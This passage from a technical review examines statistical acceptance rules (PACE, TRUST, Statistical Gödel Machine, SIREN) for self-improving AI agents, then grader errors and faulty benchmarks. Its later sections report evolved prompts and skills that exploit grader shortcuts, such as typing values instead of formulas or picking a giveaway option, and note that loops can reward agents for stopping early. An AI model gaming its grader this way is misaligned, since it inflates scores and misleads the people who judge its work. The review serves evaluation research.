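The simplest remedy is an audit set, a group of held-out tasks that the team uses only to compare the starting version with the final one. Hu and Tang measured how well audit sets of different sizes would have estimated the gain in 151 runs with 16 selection items, comparing each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The typical error in the table is the root mean square, and all errors are in percentage points.

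| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection-set scores, corrected for luck in each round | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit of 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit of 32 items | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit of 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit of 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit of 64 items removes the bias and uses a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. However, its typical error is 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain in these runs (6.2 points). This is ordinary sampling error, close to the 5.6 points that the formula in the second section gives for a sample of that size, so measuring gains of a few points still takes several hundred items.

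When the selection set is large, a small audit can be less accurate than the score it is meant to check. With 256 selection items, the selection-set scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an audit of 64 items. The selection-set scores were still 1.8 points too high on average, so the choice is between a small bias and a larger random error.

The correction in the second row of the table needs no new tasks. It uses the item-by-item results that a loop already has to estimate how much of each winner's lead over the other candidates was luck, and reduces the lead accordingly. This nearly eliminates the average error, but under greedy acceptance the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Comparing the candidates with each other cannot reveal an error they all share, and reusing the selection set allows this error to build up.

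An audit set also works only while it doesn't influence the agent. If the team sees a disappointing result, changes the agent and audits it again on the same tasks, the audit set starts to become another selection set. Dwork and colleagues describe the same problem with holdout sets, which analysts usually reuse.

### Correcting the score of a tuned system

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN for reporting results after a search. It treats the system and its search method as one procedure and estimates how well the procedure's output would do on new tasks. When the search ends, the team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of tasks that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool in half at random. The scores on one half set a weight for each candidate, and the other half provides the scores that these weights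 are applied to:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{S_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{S_l/T}},\qquad \text{estimate}=\sum_k q_k H_k.$$

Here $S_k$ is the score of candidate $k$ on the first half, $H_k$ is its score on the second, and $T$ is a constant that controls how much more weight higher scores get. SIREN averages the estimate over ten random splits, then calculates a confidence interval that allows for noise in both the weights and the final scores.

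For the interval to be valid, the tasks must be independent draws from one population, the shortlist must stay fixed, and the weights must change smoothly with the scores. The proof covers only the limit in which the pool becomes very large while the number of candidates stays the same. Choosing the highest scorer breaks the smoothness condition. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with about 94% to 96% for the smooth weights.

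Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open-weight models and two search methods. The highest score on the shortlist averaged 1 to 3 points above the value that SIREN is designed to estimate. That value is close to the average quality of the shortlist, because the experiments set $T$ to 1, with scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, two candidates that score 40% and 30% would get weights of 52% and 48%. A team that deploys the best candidate should therefore expect it to perform better than the value that SIREN estimates.

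A separate analysis compared each method with its own target on new data. The highest score was off by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN by 0.24. The winner's curse was very small in this experiment, probably because the pools contained more than 1,100 questions and the shortlists only six or ten candidates. The experiment gives little indication of how SIREN would do with 60 tasks, where each half would contain 30 and the large-sample theory would be much less reliable.

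SIREN also takes the completed search as given, so its interval leaves out run-to-run variation, $\tau$. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction better suits a team that wants to know about the single version it kept, because it gives valid intervals for the winner. It allows any dependence between the candidates' scores, which matters when all of them attempt the same tasks, and it adjusts to the amount of selection bias.

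## Which acceptance rules prevent false improvements, and what do they cost?

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and their results differ on 12 of the 60 tasks. The candidate then has a 50% chance of winning each of these discordant tasks. The greedy rule accepts the candidate if it wins at least seven of them, which happens 39% of the time. Over 30 independent rounds of such changes, the loop would accept about 12 and record them as improvements.

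If a round tests four candidates that are only as good as the incumbent, at least one will outscore it 80% of the time, ignoring ties, because each of the five versions is equally likely to score highest.

Stricter rules accept fewer false improvements but reject more real ones. The table shows both effects for a single candidate and 12 discordant tasks. In the last column, the candidate has a true gain of 6.7 points, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning each discordant task.

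| Rule | Wins needed | Accepts a change with no effect | Accepts a true gain of 6.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7 of 12 | 39% | 82% |
| McNemar's exact test, one-sided 5% level | 10 of 12 | 1.9% | 18% |
| PACE, 5% level | first 8, or 10 of the first 11 | 0.8% | 9% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, tenth test of a run | 12 of 12 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

### Testing by betting

McNemar's test requires the team to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the loop checked the p-value after every task and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, it would falsely accept candidates more than 5% of the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that allows this kind of checking. It works like a series of bets that the candidate will win the next discordant task.

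The test starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each discordant task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. In general, with a bet of $\lambda$ and an error level of $\alpha$, the rule is

$$E\leftarrow E\,(1\pm\lambda),\qquad \text{accept when } E\ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

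where the sign is plus for a win and minus for a loss. PACE sets $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$.

Eight straight wins bring the wealth to 25.6, which is enough for PACE to accept the candidate. Eight wins and four losses leave it at only 1.6, so PACE normally rejects the candidate in the running example. It accepts the candidate only if all eight wins come first, because the test then stops before it reaches the losses.

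The 5% guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$, which is 5% for a threshold of 20. If more than 5% of tests on such candidates reached 20, a gambler who always stopped at that moment would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair or unfavourable bets. The limit applies to the whole test, so the loop can check the wealth after each task and stop at any time. Statisticians call the wealth an e-value and the sequence of wealths an e-process.

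With a fixed bet of one half, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant tasks, because a loss halves the wealth and a win raises it by only 50%. If two versions disagree on a fifth of tasks and the true gain is 3.4 points, the candidate wins 58.5% of the discordant tasks. The wealth then tends to shrink towards zero, and the chance that PACE ever accepts the candidate is at most 35%, even with unlimited tasks. A bet of 17% would make the wealth grow and typically reach 20 after about 1,000 tasks. The proof allows any bet chosen before the next result is known, so a team can use smaller bets or average the wealth from several bet sizes.

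### What each rule guarantees

PACE limits the chance of error in each individual decision. Over 30 rounds of worthless changes, its guarantee would still allow up to 1.5 false acceptances on average. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be nearly 80%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a stricter target. They limit the chance of accepting even one non-improving change in the whole run to a level $\delta$, such as 5%. This replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with statistical evidence. Each test receives part of the error budget before its results are known, for example

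$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. These levels never add up to more than $\delta$. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error, so the chance of any error in the run stays within $\delta$ even if the tests influence one another. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. A loop can meet this condition by fixing the candidate before drawing new tasks. The agent must also be unable to change the grader, the test data or the record of the budget it has spent.

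Candidates become harder to accept as the run continues. With an exact paired test and 12 discordant tasks, the tenth candidate would have to win all 12 to be accepted. From the fourteenth test onwards, even 12 wins out of 12 would be too weak, so the loop could accept nothing more. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from any one test can be, the expected number of acceptances is finite, however long the run.

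TRUST, the method of Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm:

$$\mathrm{FER}_\varepsilon=E\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le q.$$

Here $R$ is the number of accepted changes in the run, and $F$ is the number of those that lower the true score by at least $\varepsilon$. The guarantee allows some mistakes in a run with many good changes. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues set $q$ to 30% and $\varepsilon$ to 10 percentage points, so on average at most 30% of the accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. A run in which every accepted change lowers it by 9 points would still be permitted. The error rates measured in their experiments were much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

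### How TRUST sets its threshold

TRUST spreads its error budget over the planned rounds. With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, the default level for the first test is 0.01, so the candidate's wealth must reach 100. TRUST multiplies this level by one plus the number of changes accepted so far, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted changes. After two acceptances, the level is 0.03 and the required wealth falls to about 33. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the history, and moves more of the budget to promising candidates. Because this happens before the test, a poor allocation can waste budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

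The tolerated loss changes the odds of the bets. TRUST tests whether the candidate is at least 10 points worse, and updates the wealth after each task by

$$M\leftarrow M\left[1+\eta\,\frac{Y-u}{u}\right],\qquad u=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}+\zeta\beta.$$

$Y$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is the size of the bet. On tasks that the loop has never used, $\zeta=0$ and $u=0.45$. With a bet of one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.61, a tie by 1.056 and a loss by 0.5. Ties count in the candidate's favour because they are evidence against a large loss.

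In the running example, 8 wins, 4 losses and 48 ties give TRUST a wealth of 38, compared with 1.6 for PACE. Nine wins and three losses would give 122, enough to pass even in the first round. A change that had no effect on any result would pass after 86 tied tasks. TRUST is therefore much more likely than PACE to accept changes that make little difference.

The last term in the formula, $\zeta\beta$, corrects for reused tasks. Here $\zeta$ is the chance that the next task has appeared in an earlier test, and $\beta$ is the allowance for the advantage this might give a candidate. If every task has been used before, the default $\beta=0.01$ reduces the wealth in the example from 38 to 19.

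The proof depends on this 2-point allowance for task reuse being large enough. It assumes that a candidate whose true loss is at least 10 points will, on average, appear at least 8 points worse on reused tasks, whatever happened earlier in the run. Gao and colleagues do not derive the 2-point figure from a model of how the proposer uses feedback, and they leave open how to estimate it from data. The proof also requires the original pool to be a random sample from the task population and the candidate to be fixed before the test begins.

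According to a second theorem, TRUST will accept nearly every improving candidate as the number of tasks grows. The theorem requires each test to use a vanishingly small part of the pool, a condition that poorly fits a loop that keeps drawing from the same 200 tasks.

### Experiments with planted and known improvements

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school math problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the loop scored the edit on the same 40 tasks. ZayxShawn audited the accepted edits on another 120 tasks and counted an acceptance as false if the edit did not raise the score on those tasks.

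In one experiment, the prompt began with a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large real improvement. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule kept 3.4 edits per run, of which 42% were false. PACE kept one edit per run, always the real improvement. Both rules raised accuracy by 57 points, but PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped its tests early. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much that this difference is within the noise of five runs.

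A gain of 57 points is easy to find. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points. The greedy rule recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models sampled their answers at random. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. With the smallest model, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With the largest, every accepted edit was false but accuracy did not change, which means many of these errors were harmless. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments. This suggests that most of the benefit came from requiring strong paired evidence, and that betting added the ability to stop early.

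Wu and colleagues tested acceptance rules in a setting where they could calculate the true value of every change. The task was to approximate integrals with a standard numerical method, and each change altered the number of intervals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. Accepting any gain on eight sampled tasks led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, while the Statistical Gödel Machine had none. It also reached a higher final success rate (77.7% compared with 75.8%) but used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% level, without limiting the error rate over the whole run, also led to no false acceptances. It matched the Statistical Gödel Machine's success rate with slightly fewer evaluations.

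When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the eight-task rule made no errors. All the rules that accepted changes reached the same final success rate, and the Statistical Gödel Machine used three times as many evaluations for no benefit.

In four other simulations with a mixture of good, neutral and harmful changes, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs contained a false acceptance under the run-level limit, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each test had its own 5% limit. At least 98.7% of this reduction came from rejecting neutral changes. The run-level limit also led to a lower final score in all four simulations because it missed more improvements. In one of them, it accepted 5.0 beneficial changes per run instead of 5.4 and used 7,135 evaluations instead of 5,960. A small improvement had a 29% chance of being accepted at the 5% level, but a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test.

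Wu and colleagues also applied their rule to a small image classifier whose weights changed through further training. They tested each candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where its parent was right, so the rule accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points in development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the rule rejected it. A strict rule can make clear decisions with 25,000 draws, but testing a coding agent on 60 tasks provides far less evidence.

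### TRUST against greedy acceptance

Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on HotpotQA (multi-document questions), DROP (reading questions that require arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). The agent could edit its reasoning steps, routing, memory and workflow. They tested two models on each benchmark and ran each combination five times, for 30 rounds per run, with 200 tasks for selection and 300 held-out tasks. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine differ in the formula used to judge the evidence, which is either a Hoeffding or a Bernstein bound. The table averages the six combinations of model and benchmark.

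| Rule | Held-out gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent | Improving changes accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

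TRUST reduced the share of non-improving acceptances from 45.59% under greedy acceptance to 2.78%. The 2.78% comes from two of its 30 runs, in which half and a third of the accepted changes failed to improve the agent. PACE had one such run, so the data don't favor either rule on this measure. The difference between both rules and greedy acceptance is far too large to be due to chance, though its exact size is less certain. When two versions of an agent get different results on a fifth of tasks, the difference between them measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.6 points, which is too large to tell whether a small change helped.

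The effect on final performance was much smaller. TRUST's average gain was 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule's, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the runs are independent. TRUST did better than the greedy rule in four of the six settings and worse in the other two. TRUST beat PACE in all six, by 2.4 points on average. TRUST accepted only 14% of the improving changes, yet it gained as much as a rule that accepted half of them, probably because a few large improvements accounted for most of the gain.

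The Bernstein version of the Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted a change, and the Hoeffding version accepted three across all 30 runs, partly because of the formulas they use. At a level of 0.025 with 200 tasks, a Hoeffding bound requires a measured gain of 19 points. If scores are pass-or-fail and the old and new agents disagree on 40 of those tasks, the exact paired test at the same level requires only 27 wins and 13 losses, a gain of 7 points. A run-level guarantee therefore need not be quite as restrictive as these results suggest, although its later tests would still require much more evidence.

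Gao and colleagues also varied TRUST's settings on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the reuse correction, 23.3% of accepted changes failed to improve the agent, compared with 10% at the default correction and none at three times the default. The agent gained 11.0 points without the correction and 11.6 with the default, a difference well within the noise. Using a language model to distribute the error budget raised the final score from 43.8% to 44.9%, which is also well within the noise.

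### The gains reported for SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an agent design in which every change must pass a statistical gate. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. Each figure comes from a single run.

The evidence would be strongest if SEA solved every task the comparison agent solved, plus four or five more. The exact one-sided p-values would then be $1/2^4=0.06$ and $1/2^5=0.03$. A coding agent is unlikely to be this consistent. Given the noise between attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two attempts by an unchanged agent would disagree on about 12 of 52 tasks. A gain of four tasks might then consist of 8 wins and 4 losses ($p=0.19$), and a gain of five might consist of 9 wins and 4 losses ($p=0.13$). Pooling the two results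 would give 17 wins and 8 losses, with a p-value of about 0.05. The two results are encouraging but weak evidence, and Sengupta leaves measuring run-to-run variation to future work.

Sengupta's SWE-bench runs don't test the gate for harness edits, which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Sengupta left the gate out because it took too long, so the gains must come from other parts of the system, such as a search guided by tests that the model writes from the issue. The guarantees are also incomplete, because the paper deliberately leaves open whether the published theorems still hold when an agent generates its own data and evaluations.

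### Whole runs in which stricter rules did not help

In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second was select-then-confirm, which chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third was a Bayes rule that used pilot runs to estimate how often changes help, and accepted a candidate only if both its measured gain and its estimated true gain were positive. The table shows the results for 32 runs per rule and set size, with the four settings weighted equally.

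| Rule | 16 tasks: accepted | 16 tasks: harmful | 16 tasks: held-out gain | 64 tasks: accepted | 64 tasks: harmful | 64 tasks: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 28% | 7.2 | 111 | 31% | 9.3 |
| McNemar | 3 | 0% | 2.0 | 28 | 18% | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 16% | 5.6 | 60 | 27% | 8.6 |
| Bayes rule | 50 | 30% | 5.0 | 82 | 30% | 8.1 |

None of the alternative rules beat greedy acceptance on average. With 16 tasks, McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so it missed most of the available gain on TREC. Greedy acceptance finished 1.6 points ahead of select-then-confirm and 2.1 points ahead of the Bayes rule, but neither difference was statistically significant. The Bayes rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

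The same kinds of rule had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on tasks the loop had not used. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes rule raised it by 0.28. PACE, in its published form, raised it by only 0.02 because it almost never accepted anything. With 128 tasks, most of the harm from greedy acceptance disappeared, so a stricter rule lost most of its advantage. The average gain was 0.50 points for greedy decisions, 0.43 for PACE and 0.66 for the Bayes rule.

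Hu and Tang point out that the guarantees of McNemar's test and PACE apply only to one fixed candidate on fresh tasks. A real loop that chooses the best of several candidates before the test breaks the first condition. If four candidates are no better than the incumbent, the best of them passes a test at the 5% level about 14% of the time. Dividing the error level by four would correct for this choice, but PACE would then require a wealth of 80 instead of 20 to accept a candidate.

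Reusing tasks across rounds breaks the second condition. The proposer may adapt its changes to those tasks, which makes false acceptances more likely. An incumbent that scored well by luck is harder to beat, which makes them less likely. The size and direction of the resulting error are therefore unknown. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit and treats PACE's behaviour over a whole run as a question for experiments.

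Hu and Tang tried a betting test that adjusts its bets to earlier results, but they did not run the published version of PACE through complete loops. These experiments were exploratory, with three runs per setting. With 16 tasks, the test accepted nothing in any of 12 runs. With 64 tasks on TREC, it finished 2 to 10 points behind the greedy rule. On Banking77 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it again accepted nothing and finished almost 4 points ahead, because the greedy rule had made the agent worse.

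### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. All of them find that strict statistical tests reduce bad acceptances, but the evidence that this produces a better final agent is much weaker. TRUST scored 1.2 points above greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points below it, but each difference is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the two results differ by less than two standard errors.

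The supply of improvements matters a great deal. In the PACE experiments without a large gain to find, rejecting everything was close to the best policy, and the greedy rule could only do damage. On TREC, most or all of the first rewrites were improvements, so every rejection in the early rounds had a cost. Hu and Tang derive the best threshold for a single decision when measurement errors are independent and normally distributed:

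$$\text{threshold}=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposed change, $\lambda$ is the spread of the true effects, and $e$ is the error in a measured gain. If the average change has no effect, the threshold is zero and the greedy rule is optimal. With 60 tasks, $e$ is about 5.8 points. If the average change lowers the score by 3 points and $\lambda$ is 4.1 points, the best threshold is 6 points. A 5% test would require a gain of 9.5 points whether changes usually help or harm. The candidate in the running example has a measured gain of 6.7 points, so it would pass the 6-point threshold but fail the 5% test.

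The size of the selection set probably explains much of the rest. Gao and colleagues had 200 selection tasks, and the changes they tested included some very large improvements. Hu and Tang used only 16 or 64 selection tasks with their alternative rules. PACE requires at least eight more wins than losses to accept a change, which is rare with 16 tasks. As the table shows, moving from 16 to 64 tasks narrowed the gap between McNemar's test and greedy acceptance from 5.1 to 1.6 points. The gap might have disappeared with 200 tasks, but Hu and Tang did not test a stricter rule on a set that large.

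The rules also differ. Hu and Tang did not test TRUST, which is easier to pass than an ordinary 5% test because it allows some loss. They also chose among four candidates per round, while PACE received one. Their results therefore leave open whether TRUST would fail in their loops, and Gao and colleagues did not show that it would succeed with a few dozen tasks.

A team with a fixed budget can use a larger selection set instead of a stricter rule. On TREC with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the set from 16 to 256 tasks added 10.5 points to the greedy rule's gain but required 16 times as many evaluations. The best alternative rule with 16 tasks added 2.1 points. None of these studies compares greedy acceptance on a large set with a strict rule that uses the same number of evaluations.

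## Does a higher grader score mean a better agent?

Even a strict acceptance rule depends on the grader correctly identifying solved tasks, and graders make mistakes. Mistakes that affect both versions of the agent equally make a real gain harder to detect. If a change leads the grader to make more mistakes in the candidate's favour, the score rises although the agent is no better, and a stricter statistical test will not detect the problem.

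### How grading errors hide a real gain

Suppose a grader passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and fails a share $m$ of right ones. An agent with a true success rate of $\theta$ then has an expected score of

$$p=(1-m)\theta+f(1-\theta)=f+(1-m-f)\theta.$$

Rogan and Gladen used this relation in 1978 to correct for imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as graders. If $f$ and $m$ are the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain times $1-m-f$. With errors of 5% in each direction, the running example's true gain of 6.7 points is measured as 6.0. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, cites a much worse model judge, which passed 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. Those error rates give a factor of 0.50 and reduce the measured gain to 3.4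 points.

Halving the visible gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, from about 350 to 1,400, because that number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gain. This assumes that the two versions' graded results disagree as often as their true results do. If the judge errs independently on each answer, its errors also create new disagreements. In the running example, the share of tasks on which the graded results disagree would double from 20% to 40%, and the test would need about 2,800 tasks.

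Grading errors tied to particular tasks do less harm. If the grader rejects every answer on 10 of the 60 tasks, both versions fail those tasks, and the set compares the versions about as well as 50 sound tasks would.

### Errors that a change can exploit

The arithmetic is different when an edit alters the error rates themselves. Suppose both versions truly solve 40% of tasks and the grader fails 5% of right answers. It passes 2% of the incumbent's wrong answers, which gives the incumbent a score of 39.2%. The candidate has learned to end each answer with a confident summary, and the grader now passes 12% of its wrong answers. The candidate scores 45.2%, a gain of 6 points with no gain in ability. For a constant $\theta$, the change in score is

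$$(1-\theta)\,\Delta f-\theta\,\Delta m.$$

Adding tasks only makes this false gain easier to detect. With 60 tasks, noise would usually hide it. With 500 tasks, and versions that disagree on a fifth of them, a paired test would detect it more than 80% of the time. The conclusion that the candidate has a higher expected score would be correct.

A candidate can also gain by lowering $m$, for example by writing its answers in a form the grader can read. The newly credited answers are right, but the incumbent may have found the same answers and not received credit for them. The change is useful to anyone who needs that format, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become better at mathematics or document search.

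### When one sentence reproduces the gain

Zeng and colleagues, whose noise measurements appear above, also examined the gains of 10 to 40 points that are too large for noise to explain. Their audit covered twelve benchmarks and three models, using prompts and skills released with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite and others from their own runs.

A language-model agent went through these texts one instruction at a time and flagged any that could explain the gain. The researchers checked each flagged instruction by hand against the benchmark's grader. They then wrote the most likely cause as a single rule, added it to the starting agent's prompt, and did not revise it after seeing the results. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, this one rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. (Most of the "rules" are one sentence long, though the one for ALFWorld is a short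 search procedure.)

In the second test, Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders on eight benchmarks where they had found a shortcut. They restored the official evaluation, removed questions that gave the answer away, or graded answers by meaning instead of exact wording. When they scored the same evolved prompts and skills again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows gains over the starting agent for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points.

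| Benchmark | Shortcut | Evolved version | One rule | Evolved version, repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Grader read every formula as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Parser accepted only a bare integer | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option was correct whenever it appeared | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | Prompt left out the official format instruction | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
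| DocVQA | Grader required near-exact wording | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | Grader required exact wording | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | Grader required exact wording | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

Most of these shortcuts work by lowering $m$. On AIME, the starting agent scored 11.5% with the original parser and 80.3% with the repaired one, so the original parser rejected about 86% of the agent's right answers. The evolved prompt cut that share to about 38%. Nearly all of the 39.5-point gain came from problems the agent could already solve.

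In 46 of the 106 test questions in LiveMathematicianBench, one option is a statement that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option is the right answer all 46 times, so a model can earn those points by picking it without doing any mathematics, even though the answer key contains no errors.

Noisy selection also favours shortcuts over real improvements because a shortcut helps on most tasks at once. Under the original SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values instead of formulas adds about 30 points, and this habit appeared in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. It still adds about 6 points under the repaired grader because the recalculation software can't evaluate some formulas. That gain equals two or three tasks in a selection set of 39, and only 2 of 12 newly evolved versions kept the habit.

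### Gains that survived the repair

Some of the gains were real. On HotpotQA, GEPA kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair, and a further experiment traced the improvement to better retrieval of the supporting articles. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark with no known shortcut, a one-sentence rule recovered only 41% to 43% of the gain for two models but 91% for the third. That rule was a sensible search strategy, so recovering a gain with one sentence does not prove the gain came from a shortcut.

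Two harness methods gained 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, again with no shortcut in the grader. The starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run that changed only that limit gained 29 points. The improvement is real, but its size mostly reflects how badly the starting agent was set up.

In other cases, the rule failed because the models did not follow it. On LiveMathematicianBench questions where the "stronger result" option was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 27% of the time after reading the rule and 92% of the time after reading the full evolved skill. The search had found both the shortcut and an effective way to get the model to use it. The skill gave a reason for the choice, made that option the default, listed its usual wordings and repeated the advice just before the answer.

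Evolving new versions under the repaired graders did not bring the large gains back. The text methods gained at most 1.9 points on OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, except for one 5.8-point gain by versions that avoided functions the recalculation software did not support. Repaired graders can still leave shortcuts. The repaired spreadsheet grader compares only values, so it passes a typed number where the user asked for a formula. With the same two models, AHE gained 11 to 13 points on the 151 tasks where the user asked for formulas and only 3 to 4 points on the other 130.

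The repaired scores also have limits. Grading by meaning relied on two model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were also two of the three models under test. On some benchmarks, starting scores were already high under correct grading, which left little room for improvement. The starting agents scored 88% to 94% on DocVQA, so a gain near zero there is weak evidence about what the methods could do on harder questions.

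### Faults in the coding benchmarks

Graders for coding agents run tests taken from real software projects. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, even though running tests seems more objective than exact matching.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The 59.4% applies only to this hard subset, but even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark has serious faults.

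The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires details missing from the issue. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features the task description leaves out. These faults raise $m$ for both versions and mostly hide real gains. They could also mislead a proposer that studies failed attempts, because it would look for a defect in an agent that had fixed the bug.

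Contamination is a separate problem. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled the Django release that introduced the parameter the tests required. If the model is frozen, both versions of an agent rely on the same training data. But an edit that encouraged the model to recall a project's later history could raise the agent's score on old issues without helping on new ones.

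OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low.

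By these estimates, a random sample of 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks would contain 16 to 20 broken ones. The best public score had reached 80.3%. Even if the top-scoring model solved every sound task, 8 to 14 of those percentage points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. It is the more dangerous kind of fault for a self-improving agent, because the loop would reward edits that make the agent stop early.

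Terminal-Bench needed repairs on a similar scale. The release notes of Terminal-Bench (2026) describe fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. In nine, outside software or websites had changed since the team built the benchmark. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions contradicted the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL.

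The repairs raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by 12.1 points. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs hardly changed the order of 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958). Even with a correlation that high across agents of very different strength, agents of similar strength can swap places, and two versions of one agent are usually similar in strength. Zeng and colleagues ran their Terminal-Bench experiments on the repaired version, so these 28 faults do not explain the noise they measured.

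### How to count cheating

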